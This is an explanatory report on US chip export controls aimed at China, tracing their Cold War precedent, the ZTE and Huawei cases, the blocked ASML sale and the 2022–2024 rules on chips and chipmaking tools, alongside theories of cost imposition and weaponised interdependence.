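# Chip export controls and the power of the United States and China to impose costs on each other

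## What it means to impose costs by withholding chips

An export control is a rule by which a government forbids firms to send certain goods, software or know-how abroad, or requires them to ask permission first. Since October 2022, the United States has used such rules to restrict China's access to the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and to the machines that make those chips. China has responded mainly with controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, motors and electronics, and on other minerals. Each government can therefore withhold something that the other's industries need. This raises the questions of which side can hurt the other and whether the controls leave one side ahead or keep the two in balance. The answers may differ between computing power and supplies of minerals and metals.

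American officials have given more than one purpose for export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, described them as a tool to "impose costs on adversaries, and even over time degrade their battlefield capabilities", as quoted in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a Texas National Security Review article on the controls and their Cold War forerunner. Imposing costs on an adversary and weakening it are separate aims, though, and a control that serves one may do little for the other.

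### Compute and the chip supply chain

The AI model behind a chatbot is a very large set of numbers called parameters. To train it, a developer repeatedly runs text, images or code through it, measures the error in its predictions, and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error. Most of this work is multiplying large grids of numbers, and graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips, together called accelerators, can do many of these multiplications at once. More computing power, or compute, lets a developer train a larger model on more data, which has generally produced better models. Developers also need compute to answer users and run research experiments. According to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 25,000 GPUs to train, and training a single leading model could take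 millions by 2030.

Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a chip from the American firm Nvidia, usually measured in peak 8-bit operations per second.

Nvidia designs chips and leaves the manufacturing to others. Edward Fishman, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, puts its share of the market for AI chips above 85 per cent. Its engineers, like those of Huawei in China, use electronic design automation software to lay out billions of transistors. The software turns a circuit design into manufacturing instructions and simulates the trade-offs between speed and power use. Three suppliers lead that market: Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, which is German-owned but based in the United States. Huawei is trying to remove American components and software from its supply chain. CSIS considers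 design software harder to replace than the phone operating system, which Huawei built on open-source foundations after it lost access to Android in 2019. Design software needs proprietary algorithms and models of the manufacturing process that draw on decades of factory experience.

A factory then prints the circuit onto a silicon wafer with light, a step called lithography. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, sells machines that print with it. Less than 1 per cent of the energy from the light source reaches the wafer, and the first machines cost more than $100 million; Intel was among the firms that doubted they would ever be viable. The older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines can make more advanced chips than many experts expected. In 2022 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, used them to reach the 7-nanometre class of chips by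 splitting each fine pattern into several coarser exposures, one laid over another. This let SMIC make the chips without EUV machines, but the extra exposures raise the cost and the chance of error.

TSMC in Taiwan fabricates most leading AI chips, using equipment from ASML, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and American toolmakers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. A fast processor is of little use if data reach it slowly, so an AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory chips beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most HBM. TSMC also does most of the packaging, the step that joins memory and processor on a common base.

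A chokepoint is a stage of a supply chain with so few suppliers that one government can cut others off. Fishman argues that a country needs a near monopoly to have one, and that being the market leader is not enough. He counts AI chips as an American chokepoint and rare earths, of which China refines roughly 90 per cent, as a Chinese one. US firms hold chip design and most design software, but the most advanced lithography, most leading-edge fabrication and much of the memory are in the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. To cut off access to those stages, Washington needs either the consent of other governments or laws that reach their firms.

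### How a US export control works

Congress gave the president broad authority over exports, with no expiry date, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules and enforces them.

To find out whether a sale needs a licence, an exporter first checks the item against BIS's Commerce Control List, which gives each sensitive good, program or piece of know-how a code and the reasons for controlling it. The code 3A090, for example, covers advanced computing chips and uses technical thresholds to separate them from ordinary ones. The exporter then checks the destination, because the same chip may need a licence for one country but not for another. Finally, the exporter checks the buyer and the intended use. Even an ordinary product that is not on the list may need a licence if it is going to a weapons programme.

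Exporters can still sell a chip that requires a licence if officials approve their application. Officials judge each application under a review policy that BIS publishes with the rule. They usually reject applications under a presumption of denial, weigh the particular sale under case-by-case review, and approve most applications under a presumption of approval. BIS can therefore switch between a near-embargo and managed trade by changing the review policy, without changing the technical threshold.

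The Entity List names foreign organisations to which nobody may send controlled goods without a licence. For some of them, the requirement covers every item under BIS's jurisdiction. BIS first published the list in 1997 to identify organisations involved in spreading weapons of mass destruction, and later used it for security and foreign policy more generally. By July 2024 it included about 715 Chinese names. A listing restricts what an organisation can buy, but Americans can still buy from it.

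Most advanced chips never pass through the United States, so lists of restricted goods and buyers would cover few of them without the foreign direct product rule. If Huawei designs a chip and TSMC makes it in Taiwan, no American company exports anything. But the rule can bring the chip under US law if TSMC makes it using American software or technology, or in a plant whose key equipment comes from American technology. A separate provision covers foreign goods that contain more than a small share of controlled American parts. Foreign firms have reason to comply because BIS can cut off a violator's supply of American tools, spare parts and software, and few customers are worth losing that supply.

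Under US export regulations, an export is mainly the movement of an item or the release of technology. A company that rents time on chips in another country's data centre (remote access) imports no chip, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had to treat rented compute as a separate legal problem.

### Cost-imposing strategies

The language of imposing costs comes from Cold War defence planning. In 1972 Andrew Marshall, then at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the US military, published a framework for long-term competition with the Soviet Union. He thought that because the rivalry was practically endless and both sides were short of resources, the Pentagon should ask what strategy a weapon served in that part of the contest before buying it. *New Competitive Strategies Tools and Methodologies* (Andre 1990), a review for the Pentagon, says Marshall's test of efficiency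 was that the United States should reach its goals at less cost than the Soviets would incur in reaching theirs. Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defence secretary, made "competitive strategies" official policy in 1986. Andre reports that the initiative had all but ceased to function by January 1989.

Interest in cost imposition revived with the rise of China. *Cost-Imposing Strategies* (Mahnken 2014), a primer for the Center for a New American Security, describes it as one of several kinds of competitive strategy. *A Framework for Examining Long-Term Strategic Competition Between Major Powers* (Mahnken 2017) restates the scheme, which Mahnken credits to the strategist Bradford A. Lee in a separate article for the US Naval Institute. A strategy of denial tries to convince a rival's leaders that they cannot achieve their aims. A cost-imposing strategy tries to convince them that success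 would cost too much and that accommodation would suit them better, or it draws them into wasteful spending. The other two kinds are attacks on the rival's strategy and attacks on its political system.

Mahnken advises governments to plan at least three moves: their own action, the rival's response, and a counter-action that takes advantage of that response. To do so, a government needs to understand the particular rival, have enough information to tell whether the strategy is working, and account for both sides' limited resources and bureaucratic habits. It should also consider timing, since delay is itself a cost. Mahnken would judge success partly by how much the strategy costs the rival relative to the initiator, and partly by which side has more options left and sets the pace of the competition.

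Past cases of cost imposition are harder to judge than the theory suggests. Ekman (2014), in *Winning the Peace Through Cost Imposition*, re-examined the favourite example, the American bombers that drove the Soviet Union to build a vast air defence. An earlier appraisal had put Soviet spending on surface-to-air missiles alone at $120 billion. Ekman estimated that the United States had paid about $128 billion, in 1987 dollars, for the bombers and their tankers. Both figures are incomplete, since his leaves out crews, bases and upgrades, and the Soviet one leaves out radars, guns and interceptor aircraft. Moscow might also have spent much of the money anyway, because its air defence command was influential. Ekman judged the effort a "qualified success". Chip controls raise the same two difficulties. Washington has to count the sales that American firms lose, and it cannot attribute to the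 controls money that Beijing would have spent on its chip industry anyway.

### Weaponized interdependence

Marshall's planners assumed two largely separate economies, whereas Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, dealt with rivals who trade through the same networks. They argued that networks tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers join where others already are and because large intermediaries are cheaper to use. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which they call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. Their argument contradicted earlier liberal scholars, including Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who had expected such ties to make states depend on one another and lopsided networks to even out with time.

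To exploit a hub, a state needs both authority over it and a domestic institution able to use that authority. With its European allies, the United States could monitor SWIFT, the messaging system that links the world's banks, and expel a country's banks from it. On the internet, it could spy through American companies, but no American body had the power to make them cut off another state. For chips, the United States has that power through BIS and the foreign direct product rule. Licence applications also give Washington some of the panopticon effect, since they reveal who wants which chips and for what.

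Farrell and Newman's theory fits chips imperfectly. They tested it on financial messaging and the internet, where a service becomes more valuable as more people use it and a challenger has to persuade thousands of banks or websites to switch together. If a Chinese lithography machine made good chips, one factory could use it even if every other factory stayed with ASML. The obstacle is engineering, which is formidable, but a government can work to overcome it with money and patience.

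Farrell and Newman expected targets to try to reduce their dependence. They report that Beijing began to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms firm. Targets may also develop similar ways to impose costs. *The Weaponized World Economy*, published in Foreign Affairs in 2025, presented a trade framework between Washington and Beijing as the point when Americans began to have their own methods used against them. When each side controls a hub that the other needs, the two are again mutually dependent, as Keohane and Nye described, but less peacefully than they had in mind.

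### Denial, cost imposition and leverage

A government that withholds chips may have any of three aims: denial, cost imposition or bargaining leverage. In export controls, denial means keeping the rival from getting something at all. (Mahnken uses the term more broadly, applying it to the rival's political aims.) Cost imposition means making the rival's chosen course more expensive, slower or riskier, whether or not the rival reaches its goal. Bargaining leverage means using access to chips to obtain something else, such as a trade concession or a promise to keep supplying minerals.

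Denial and cost imposition call for different rules. Denial needs complete controls that stay in place, because a few large leaks can undo it. Cost imposition can tolerate leaks as long as they are expensive. If a buyer pays twice the price for a smuggled chip, the controls have not denied the chip, but they have had modest success in imposing a cost. CSIS reads the American controls largely as cost imposition. In its view, they are meant to raise the price of entry until makeshift solutions collapse, and are not expected to be a perfect embargo.

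A supplier can threaten to cut off a customer only while it is still selling to them. Once it has stopped and the customer has learned to manage without the supply, it can still offer to lift the ban. That offer may be valuable once, but afterwards the supplier's leverage again depends on the customer's fear of losing the supply. Some therefore favour selling China chips somewhat below the best, so that its developers stay dependent on American hardware. Others object that every chip sold adds to China's compute, which withholding chips is meant to limit. A performance threshold is a compromise that denies China the chips above it while keeping China dependent on those below, which leaves the two sides to argue over where to set it.

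Leverage and denial also require opposite reputations. A threat works in bargaining only if the target believes that compliance will bring relief. If Beijing concludes that Washington will keep the controls whatever China does, it has no reason to concede anything. But if it sees Washington trade them away, it learns that pressure works. If access changes with each negotiation, a prudent buyer will look for another source even while it can still buy. Allied governments may also grow reluctant to forbid their own firms' sales for the sake of a security rule that Washington is willing to bargain away.

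### When a control pays

In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967), the economist Thomas Schelling considered a five-cent bullet and a hundred-dollar nylon vest that stops it. Anyone who values his life buys the vest. Even if the bullet achieves nothing else, it is a good investment for the gunman because it forces his adversary to spend two thousand times as much as he did. By this logic, export controls could be worthwhile even if they failed to keep China from making good chips. The comparison slightly overstates the case for controls, because a vest only protects its wearer, while a chip industry earns money and may one day take customers from the country that imposed the controls.

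Schelling wrote that comparing the two sides' costs requires an "exchange rate," meaning how much a dollar of the rival's loss is worth to the side that inflicts it. This rate depends on what the rival would otherwise have done with the resources, and it cannot be taken from currency markets or shares of national income. If a chip shortage affects Chinese video gamers but leaves the AI laboratories as well supplied as before, the United States gains nothing in the contest. A loss to one country is not always a gain to the other, because they share some interests.

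A simple account of a control then needs the yearly cost to the target (T), the yearly cost to the sender (S), the number of years until the target finds a substitute (N), and Schelling's exchange rate (w). The control's benefit to the sender is w × T × N, and its cost to the sender is S × M, where M is the number of years the sender's losses last. M may be much larger than N, because customers who have found a domestic supplier seldom come back.

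In an invented example, a control costs the target $12 billion a year and the sender $3 billion, the target needs four years to find a substitute, and w is 1. The target loses $48 billion in total. After those four years the sender has lost $12 billion and seems far ahead, but if its lost sales never return, its losses match the target's in the sixteenth year. If the target finds a substitute after two years instead, the sender's losses match the target's in the eighth year. A milder control might cost the target $8 billion a year and the sender $1 billion. If the target then feels less urgency and takes seven years to find a substitute, it loses $56 billion, more than under the stricter control.

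The real figures are much harder to obtain, and N is the hardest because the control itself changes it. After being added to the Entity List, Chinese companies drew more on scientific research and published more of it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* treats the long run as the greatest difficulty for any such policy: targets adapt, and the coalition of suppliers weakens. The calculation also leaves out the value of time. If having the best AI during a particular few years gives a country a lasting advantage, a short delay could justify a control that loses money by any ordinary accounting. Otherwise, the lost sales matter more.

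### The capability gap and mutual vulnerability

The capability gap is the difference between the two countries in computing power, or in what their AI models can do. The two measures can give different results. CSIS projected that at the end of 2025 the United States would have about 14.3 million AI accelerators and China between 4.6 and 4.8 million, excluding smuggled chips and most of those Chinese firms rent abroad. That is a threefold lead in numbers and a larger one in compute, because the American chips are faster. But CSIS doubted that national totals would determine what each country's models could do. The largest American training run it considered used about 100,000 GPUs. China had enough chips for at least one laboratory to match that, and a fair chance of matching later runs of 300,000 or 500,000. The national shortage would limit China's training runs once a single model needed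 millions of chips. The argument is stronger for training AI than for using it, because a country that wants to run AI throughout its economy and armed forces depends on its total supply of computing power.

The compute gap between the United States and China can be measured as a difference or as a ratio. If both countries double their stock of chips, the difference doubles while the ratio stays the same, so observers using the same figures can disagree about whether the gap is widening.

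Mutual vulnerability means that each side can do the other harm that it is unwilling to bear. It depends on what each buys from the other, how long its stocks would last and how soon it could find another source. If American compute doubled while China's stood still, the compute gap would grow by the full increase, but a Michigan carmaker that relied on Chinese magnets would need them as much as before, and China would still refine about nine-tenths of the world's rare earths. New refineries outside China would make the United States less vulnerable without changing the compute gap.

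"Asymmetry" can mean that one country is far ahead, or that one can impose costs that the other cannot impose in return. The United States may have the first kind of asymmetry in compute without having the second kind in trade. The two can also affect each other. If Washington needs minerals badly enough to grant chip licences in exchange for them, China can use its control over mineral supplies to narrow the gap in compute.

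## Before October 2022: the Cold War precedent and the case of Huawei

### CoCom

The United States had tried to keep advanced technology from a rival superpower once before. In 1949 Congress passed the Export Control Act, and Washington and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members, mainly NATO countries and Japan, met regularly in Paris to agree on lists of technology they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. The group was not based on a treaty, and it disbanded in 1994. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno find that CoCom's controls leaked, its lists kept growing and its members quarrelled.

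By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were working abroad to steal technology. They bribed customs officials, placed people inside Western firms and bought through dummy companies. Some companies sold willingly. Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state arms maker Kongsberg sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine had earlier refused to sell, but changed its mind when it learned that French firms were selling the Soviets similar equipment. CoCom also allowed exceptions, thousands of them each year during the détente of the 1970s.

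The US Defense Department calculated that these acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. Lind and Mastanduno give CoCom only a little of the credit for the substantial lead that remained. Soviet managers had quotas to meet and lost output whenever they stopped to install something new, and by the time engineers had copied a Western plant, Western technology had advanced. At one chemical works, managers made the British supplier rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to tell workers to use both hands and how many times to turn the valve.

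CoCom's lists grew because many goods have both military and civilian uses. In the late 1970s the Pentagon shifted its attention from finished products to the know-how for making them, which covered far more of the economy. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Washington pressed its partners to tighten controls even on personal computers with common commercial uses. The worst quarrel came after Poland declared martial law in 1981. The United States imposed sanctions on the Soviet Union and applied them to European companies supplying a Soviet pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions and fulfil their contracts.

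Lind and Mastanduno expect China to be a harder target than the Soviet Union was. Trade with the Soviet bloc never exceeded about a tenth of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Netherlands and Germany face no direct military threat from China. No standing body coordinates the suppliers, so Chinese firms can stockpile after Washington announces a control and before its partners decide to follow. Above all, Chinese companies make good use of the foreign technology they obtain, as they did in solar panels and batteries. Those industries are an imperfect guide to chipmaking, however, because nobody was withholding the Australian expertise and Californian capital that China used to build up its solar industry.

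### ZTE

The United States first demonstrated its power over a large Chinese technology company in what began as a sanctions case. In March 2017 ZTE, a maker of telecoms equipment, agreed to pay $1.19 billion for illegally shipping equipment to Iran and North Korea and obstructing the investigation. It also accepted a seven-year ban on dealing in goods subject to US export rules, which BIS suspended on condition that ZTE complied with the settlement. BIS activated the ban in April 2018. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), ZTE had told officials it was disciplining the staff responsible when it had paid them full bonuses.

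Within weeks ZTE told investors that it had ceased its "major operating activities". Fortune (2018) reported that the company could not build its products without parts from American firms such as Qualcomm and Intel, and that its supplies had run out. President Trump then announced that he and Xi Jinping were working to get the company "back into business, fast". ZTE paid a further $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, and the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) announced the end of the ban in July. According to the Benton Institute's *Commerce Sec Ross Announces $1.4 Billion ZTE Settlement*, the company also had to replace its board and senior leadership and accept another suspended ban, this time for ten years. The commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, said in Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018) that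 "we still retain the power to shut them down again".

The ban worked as bargaining leverage: ZTE accepted harsh terms because Washington could restore its supplies and was willing to do so. But the Commerce Department had described the ban as unrelated to trade disputes, and a month later the president was discussing it with Xi and lamenting lost Chinese jobs. Beijing had reason to conclude that any Chinese company using American chips could be cut off from them, whatever the legal grounds.

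### How the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC

Huawei was less exposed than ZTE because it designed many of its own chips. Its subsidiary HiSilicon designed the Kirin processors in its best phones, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. On 16 May 2019 BIS put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List, citing a US criminal indictment, and it added 46 more affiliates that August. A temporary licence let operators, including some in the US, keep existing Huawei networks running. According to one trade group, as many as a quarter of rural US carriers used Huawei equipment, and Congress authorised $1 billion to help them replace it.

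The listing did little to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. The law firm Hughes Hubbard (2020) explained that foreign manufacturers could still use American equipment and technology to make and sell most products without coming under US export controls. Huawei's revenue grew by 19 per cent in 2019.

BIS closed most of this gap on 15 May 2020 by extending the foreign direct product rule, which dates from 1959. The existing version depended on the type of good and the country it was going to. The new one depended on the customer. The text, in the Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020), includes examples that fit a Kirin chip closely:

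1. HiSilicon's engineers lay out the chip with design software that is under US control. The design is then a direct product of that software and comes under US rules, although Chinese engineers made it.
2. HiSilicon sends the design to TSMC, which makes the chip on a production line containing machines built with American technology. If any such machine is essential to production, the finished chip also comes under US rules. Testing equipment counts.
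3. TSMC knows that the chip is for Huawei, so it needs a licence from BIS to deliver it, even if the chip never leaves Asia.

Chips already in production could ship until 14 September. Caixin's *TSMC Cuts Off Computer Chip Sales to Huawei Under U.S. Sanctions* (2020) reported that TSMC had taken no new Huawei orders since the rule took effect and planned no shipments after the deadline. Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer and accounted for 14 per cent of its 2019 sales. Other customers wanted the capacity, so TSMC still expected its revenue in the next quarter to be more than 20 per cent higher than a year earlier. It therefore had less reason to fight the rule than a foundry with idle production lines would have had.

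The May rule covered only chips that Huawei had designed, so MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer that also had its chips made at TSMC, could still sell them to Huawei. In August Fortune (2020) described this as a promising way round the ban. A week later the Bureau of Industry and Security closed it with *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), which applied to chips made with American tools "no matter from whose design" if they would go into anything that Huawei made, bought or ordered. Officials would deny licences by default, except for items that could support only networks older than 5G, which they would judge case by case.

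BIS's answers to companies' comments on the May rule show that its aim had widened. One commenter argued that if Washington wanted to stop Huawei from designing its own chips, it should license American firms to sell Huawei ordinary ones. BIS declined, and also refused to exempt chip technology that had been on the market for a decade. The May rule had restricted Huawei's ability to use its own designs, and the August rule went further by restricting its supply of chips from anyone. The August rule also responded to a complaint from Qualcomm and other American chipmakers, which had warned that the ban could cost them a market worth $8 billion. BIS acknowledged that foreign rivals selling comparable goods to Huawei had an unfair advantage.

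The cut-off did not completely keep TSMC-made chips from Huawei. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC-made processor inside Huawei's latest AI chip, according to Fortune (2024), although Huawei said it had made no chips through TSMC since the 2020 rule.

### What the cut-off cost Huawei

The damage to Huawei's phone business was quick and severe. Canalys' *Apple takes global smartphone top spot as iPhone 12 demand surges* (2021) estimates that Huawei, including its cheaper Honor brand, shipped 240.6 million phones in 2019 and 188.5 million in 2020. S&P Global (2021) reported that Huawei had run out of stockpiled components, mainly because of the American ban, and had to spin off Honor to free that brand from the restrictions. In early 2021 Huawei made only 4 per cent of the phones shipped worldwide, according to PhoneArena's *Huawei accounted for just 4% of smartphone shipments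 in Q1 2021*, down from 18 per cent in 2019. Its shipments fell by more than four-fifths in 2021 as a whole, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. bans lead to a decline of over 81%*. These last two comparisons overstate the ban's effect on Huawei's own brand, because the earlier figures include Honor.

Huawei's reported revenue fell 29 per cent, from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, a drop of about $40 billion. Part of the fall reflects the loss of Honor. Revenue halved in the consumer business and fell 7 per cent in the business that sells to telecoms carriers, while sales to other enterprises grew 2 per cent (TechNode, 2022). Net profit rose 76 per cent, but Li (2022) attributed this to asset sales and greater efficiency. Huawei raised its research spending to 143 billion yuan, or 22.4 per cent of revenue, the highest share in ten years.

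China as a whole lost much less than Huawei did. In the last quarter of 2020, Huawei shipped 14.5 million fewer phones in China than a year earlier, according to Canalys' *China smartphone market declines 11% in 2020* (2021). Three Chinese rivals, Oppo, Vivo and Xiaomi, together shipped 9.9 million more, about two-thirds of Huawei's loss. In Schelling's terms, the exchange rate was poor if Washington wanted to weaken the Chinese phone industry, but better if its target was Huawei itself, whose 5G networks Washington wanted to keep out of other countries.

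The ban affected those networks less than some observers expected. Brady Wang, an analyst at Counterpoint Research, told Fortune in 2020 that without TSMC, Huawei would lose the 5G market "very fast". But *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes Huawei building its base stations with older 28-nanometre chips in place of 7-nanometre ones. Base stations, unlike phones, have the space and power supply for larger, less efficient chips. Huawei took about three years to find a substitute for its phone chips, releasing the Mate 60 with a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC in 2023. The ban hurt Huawei badly during those three years but did not permanently deny it an advanced phone chip.

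### The EUV machine that ASML did not ship

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV lithography machine to a Chinese customer, widely believed to be SMIC. Washington wanted to stop the sale but lacked the legal means. For sales to China, its rule on foreign goods with American parts applied only if those parts made up more than 25 per cent of the goods' value. The Commerce Department audited the machine and found that it was below the threshold, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*.

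American officials held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch to persuade them to block the sale, and Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, urged Prime Minister Mark Rutte to do so. When Rutte visited the White House in July 2019, officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might do with the technology. ASML's export licence had expired unused at the end of June, and the Dutch government did not renew it. The American ambassador later confirmed the pressure, according to DutchNews.nl's *US ambassador confirms pressure to refuse ASML export licence for China* (2020).

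This was denial in the strict sense, since China could not buy an EUV machine from anyone else. It also cost ASML little. Its chief executive, Peter Wennink, expected "zero impact" on its finances because other customers would take the machine, according to *ASML looks to future as focus falls on China-US tension* (2020). ASML had sold 26 EUV systems in 2019 and planned to ship 35 in 2020. It also kept selling older lithography equipment to China and expected its total sales there to rise. The Dutch had given up one sale of about $150 million, which is weak evidence of whether they would agree to give up a large part of ASML's Chinese business.

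### What Washington concluded and what China had already begun

Washington seems to have learned from both cases. A rule based on the share of American parts in a product had failed to stop the EUV sale, while a rule based on the use of American tools had stopped TSMC from supplying Huawei. From 2022, the Biden administration made wide use of the second kind of rule and moved from controls on particular companies to controls on China's chip industry as a whole. Confidence was high by then, and press reports had called the Huawei sanctions a "lethal blow". Lind and Mastanduno think this optimism was premature.

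China had started adapting before the United States cut off ZTE. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan, Made in China 2025, set a goal of 70 per cent domestic supply for core components and materials by 2025. In early 2020 Reuters put China's investment in catching up in chipmaking at tens of billions of dollars. That money cannot count as a cost of the controls. The controls did change demand. A phone maker with access to TSMC had little reason to buy from SMIC, which was years behind, until the United States cut off that access. In July 2020, on the day TSMC disclosed its break with Huawei, SMIC's shares began trading in Shanghai after the mainland's largest public offering in a decade.

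China had few ways to retaliate in kind, because no American company depended on Chinese suppliers for advanced chips as Huawei depended on TSMC. It could still hurt foreign firms that needed its market or its regulators' approval. In July 2018 Qualcomm abandoned a $44 billion takeover of the Dutch chipmaker NXP after Chinese regulators let the deadline pass without approving it, though Beijing denied any link to the trade dispute. China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned of possible consequences if the Dutch refused the EUV licence. In May 2019, two weeks after the Huawei listing, Beijing announced an "unreliable entity list" for foreign companies that cut off supplies to Chinese ones.

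The United States could therefore impose costs through chips that China could not match with chip restrictions of its own. China already dominated the refining of rare earths, but it did not restrict mineral exports in response to the ZTE, Huawei or ASML decisions. In December 2020 a new export control law took effect, which gave Beijing a general legal basis for licensing exports and for answering other countries' controls with its own.

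## October 2022 to January 2025: the rules on chips and chipmaking machines

### From a relative lead to the largest possible one

Until 2022, American officials responded to improvements in chips by raising the performance level above which an exporter of computing equipment needed a licence, so that China could buy equipment a couple of generations behind the best. An older control on whole computers still worked this way in 2023, when officials raised its threshold from 29 to 70 "weighted teraflops", a measure of speed.

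In a speech on 16 September 2022, Jake Sullivan said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in basic technologies such as advanced chips. Three weeks later BIS issued broad new controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Covington's *US Imposes Additional Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2022) linked the controls to Sullivan's speech and called the new approach "technology containment".

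The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) gave the narrower aim of limiting China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. In principle, a control with that aim could exempt civilian buyers, whereas one meant to preserve a national lead has to cover them too. BIS still required a licence for any buyer in China because exporters could not tell where a chip would end up. It pointed to China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian companies share technology with the armed forces.

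### October 2022: speed and interconnect

The rule created the code 3A090 for advanced computing chips. A chip fell under it only if it met both of two conditions:

- It could exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with other chips, not counting memory.
- Its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation, came to at least 4,800.

The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to multiply, and the formula puts chips that use different lengths on one scale. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. BIS included the interconnect speed because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, which have to keep exchanging results.

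BIS would normally refuse a licence. It also wrote a new foreign direct product rule, which extended the method it had used against Huawei to the whole of China. TSMC therefore needed a licence to send a chip above the threshold to anyone there. Chinese designers also needed a licence to send the design of such a chip to a foreign factory if they had used American software to create it. BIS expected the chip controls to bring about 1,600 more licence applications a year.

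Chips below the threshold could still need a licence if they were going into a supercomputer. BIS defined this as a system capable of 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits within 41,600 cubic feet. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second.)

Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, narrowly met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and an interconnect speed of exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Within weeks of the rule, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its interconnect slowed to 400. In 2023 it did the same with its newer H100, whose interconnect speed Nvidia gives as 900 gigabytes per second. The Chinese version, the H800, had an interconnect speed of 400. It kept the H100's full speed for AI arithmetic, which was more than three times the threshold, but it was legal because its interconnect was too slow for the rule to cover it.

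A slow interconnect slows training only while chips wait for data from one another. Engineers can reduce the wait by dividing a model so that its parts communicate less, or by having each chip calculate while data are on the way. The A800 and H800 therefore imposed a cost on Chinese developers by making training somewhat slower and harder, but did not deny them the computing power.

### Chip factories and American engineers

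BIS also wanted to stop China from making such chips itself. It put some advanced deposition tools, which lay down thin films of material on a wafer, on its control list. A much broader provision concerned the factory that would receive the goods. Any item under US jurisdiction, even an ordinary spare part, needed a licence if the exporter knew it was for a Chinese factory making one of three kinds of chip:

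- logic chips, which do the calculating, of the 16- or 14-nanometre class or finer, or with non-planar transistors (which rise above the surface of the silicon);
- DRAM, a computer's working memory, with a half-pitch of 18 nanometres or less;
- NAND flash, used for storage, with 128 layers or more.

Officials would presume denial of licences for Chinese-owned factories and decide case by case for factories owned by American and allied companies. This spared Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC, which all had factories in China, from an immediate cut-off. BIS also required licences for parts that Chinese companies would use to build their own chipmaking tools, because a ban on finished machines alone would have let them build substitutes from imported parts.

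The October rule also required "US persons", meaning American citizens, permanent residents and companies, to get a licence before shipping, servicing or helping to supply equipment for these advanced factories, even if the equipment itself was outside US jurisdiction. BIS relied on an older power to restrict Americans' support for foreign weapons programmes, and announced that work on advanced chips in China could amount to such support. An American engineer at a Dutch or Chinese company could therefore break US law by repairing a machine with no American parts. BIS expected the main part of this provision to generate five licence applications a year, which suggests that it thought people would stop the work rather than apply.

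### The Netherlands and Japan

The October rule left ASML and Tokyo Electron free to sell China many machines that their American competitors could not. After months of talks with the United States, the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed in January 2023 to introduce their own controls, but none of the three governments published the agreement. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July and covered 23 types of equipment for cleaning, deposition, lithography, etching and other steps. The Dutch controls took effect on 1 September and covered some deposition tools and ASML's better immersion lithography machines. Immersion machines are the most precise kind of DUV machine. Both governments cited national security and did not name China as the target.

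The Dutch and American rules set different limits on overlay, the accuracy with which a lithography machine places one exposure on top of another. SMIC's multiple-exposure method of making 7-nanometre chips depends on this accuracy. The Dutch controlled immersion machines with an overlay error of 1.5 nanometres or less. In October 2023 BIS set its limit at 2.4 nanometres, which extended the controls to two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i.

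In 2019 the United States had failed to block the sale of an EUV machine because it contained too few American parts. This time BIS set the permitted American share at zero for two older immersion models, so a single American component was enough to bring a sale under US control. The rule applied only to machines going to advanced Chinese factories from countries that had no control of their own. In September 2024 the Dutch government added both models to its own control list, so that ASML would again apply for its licences in The Hague instead of Washington.

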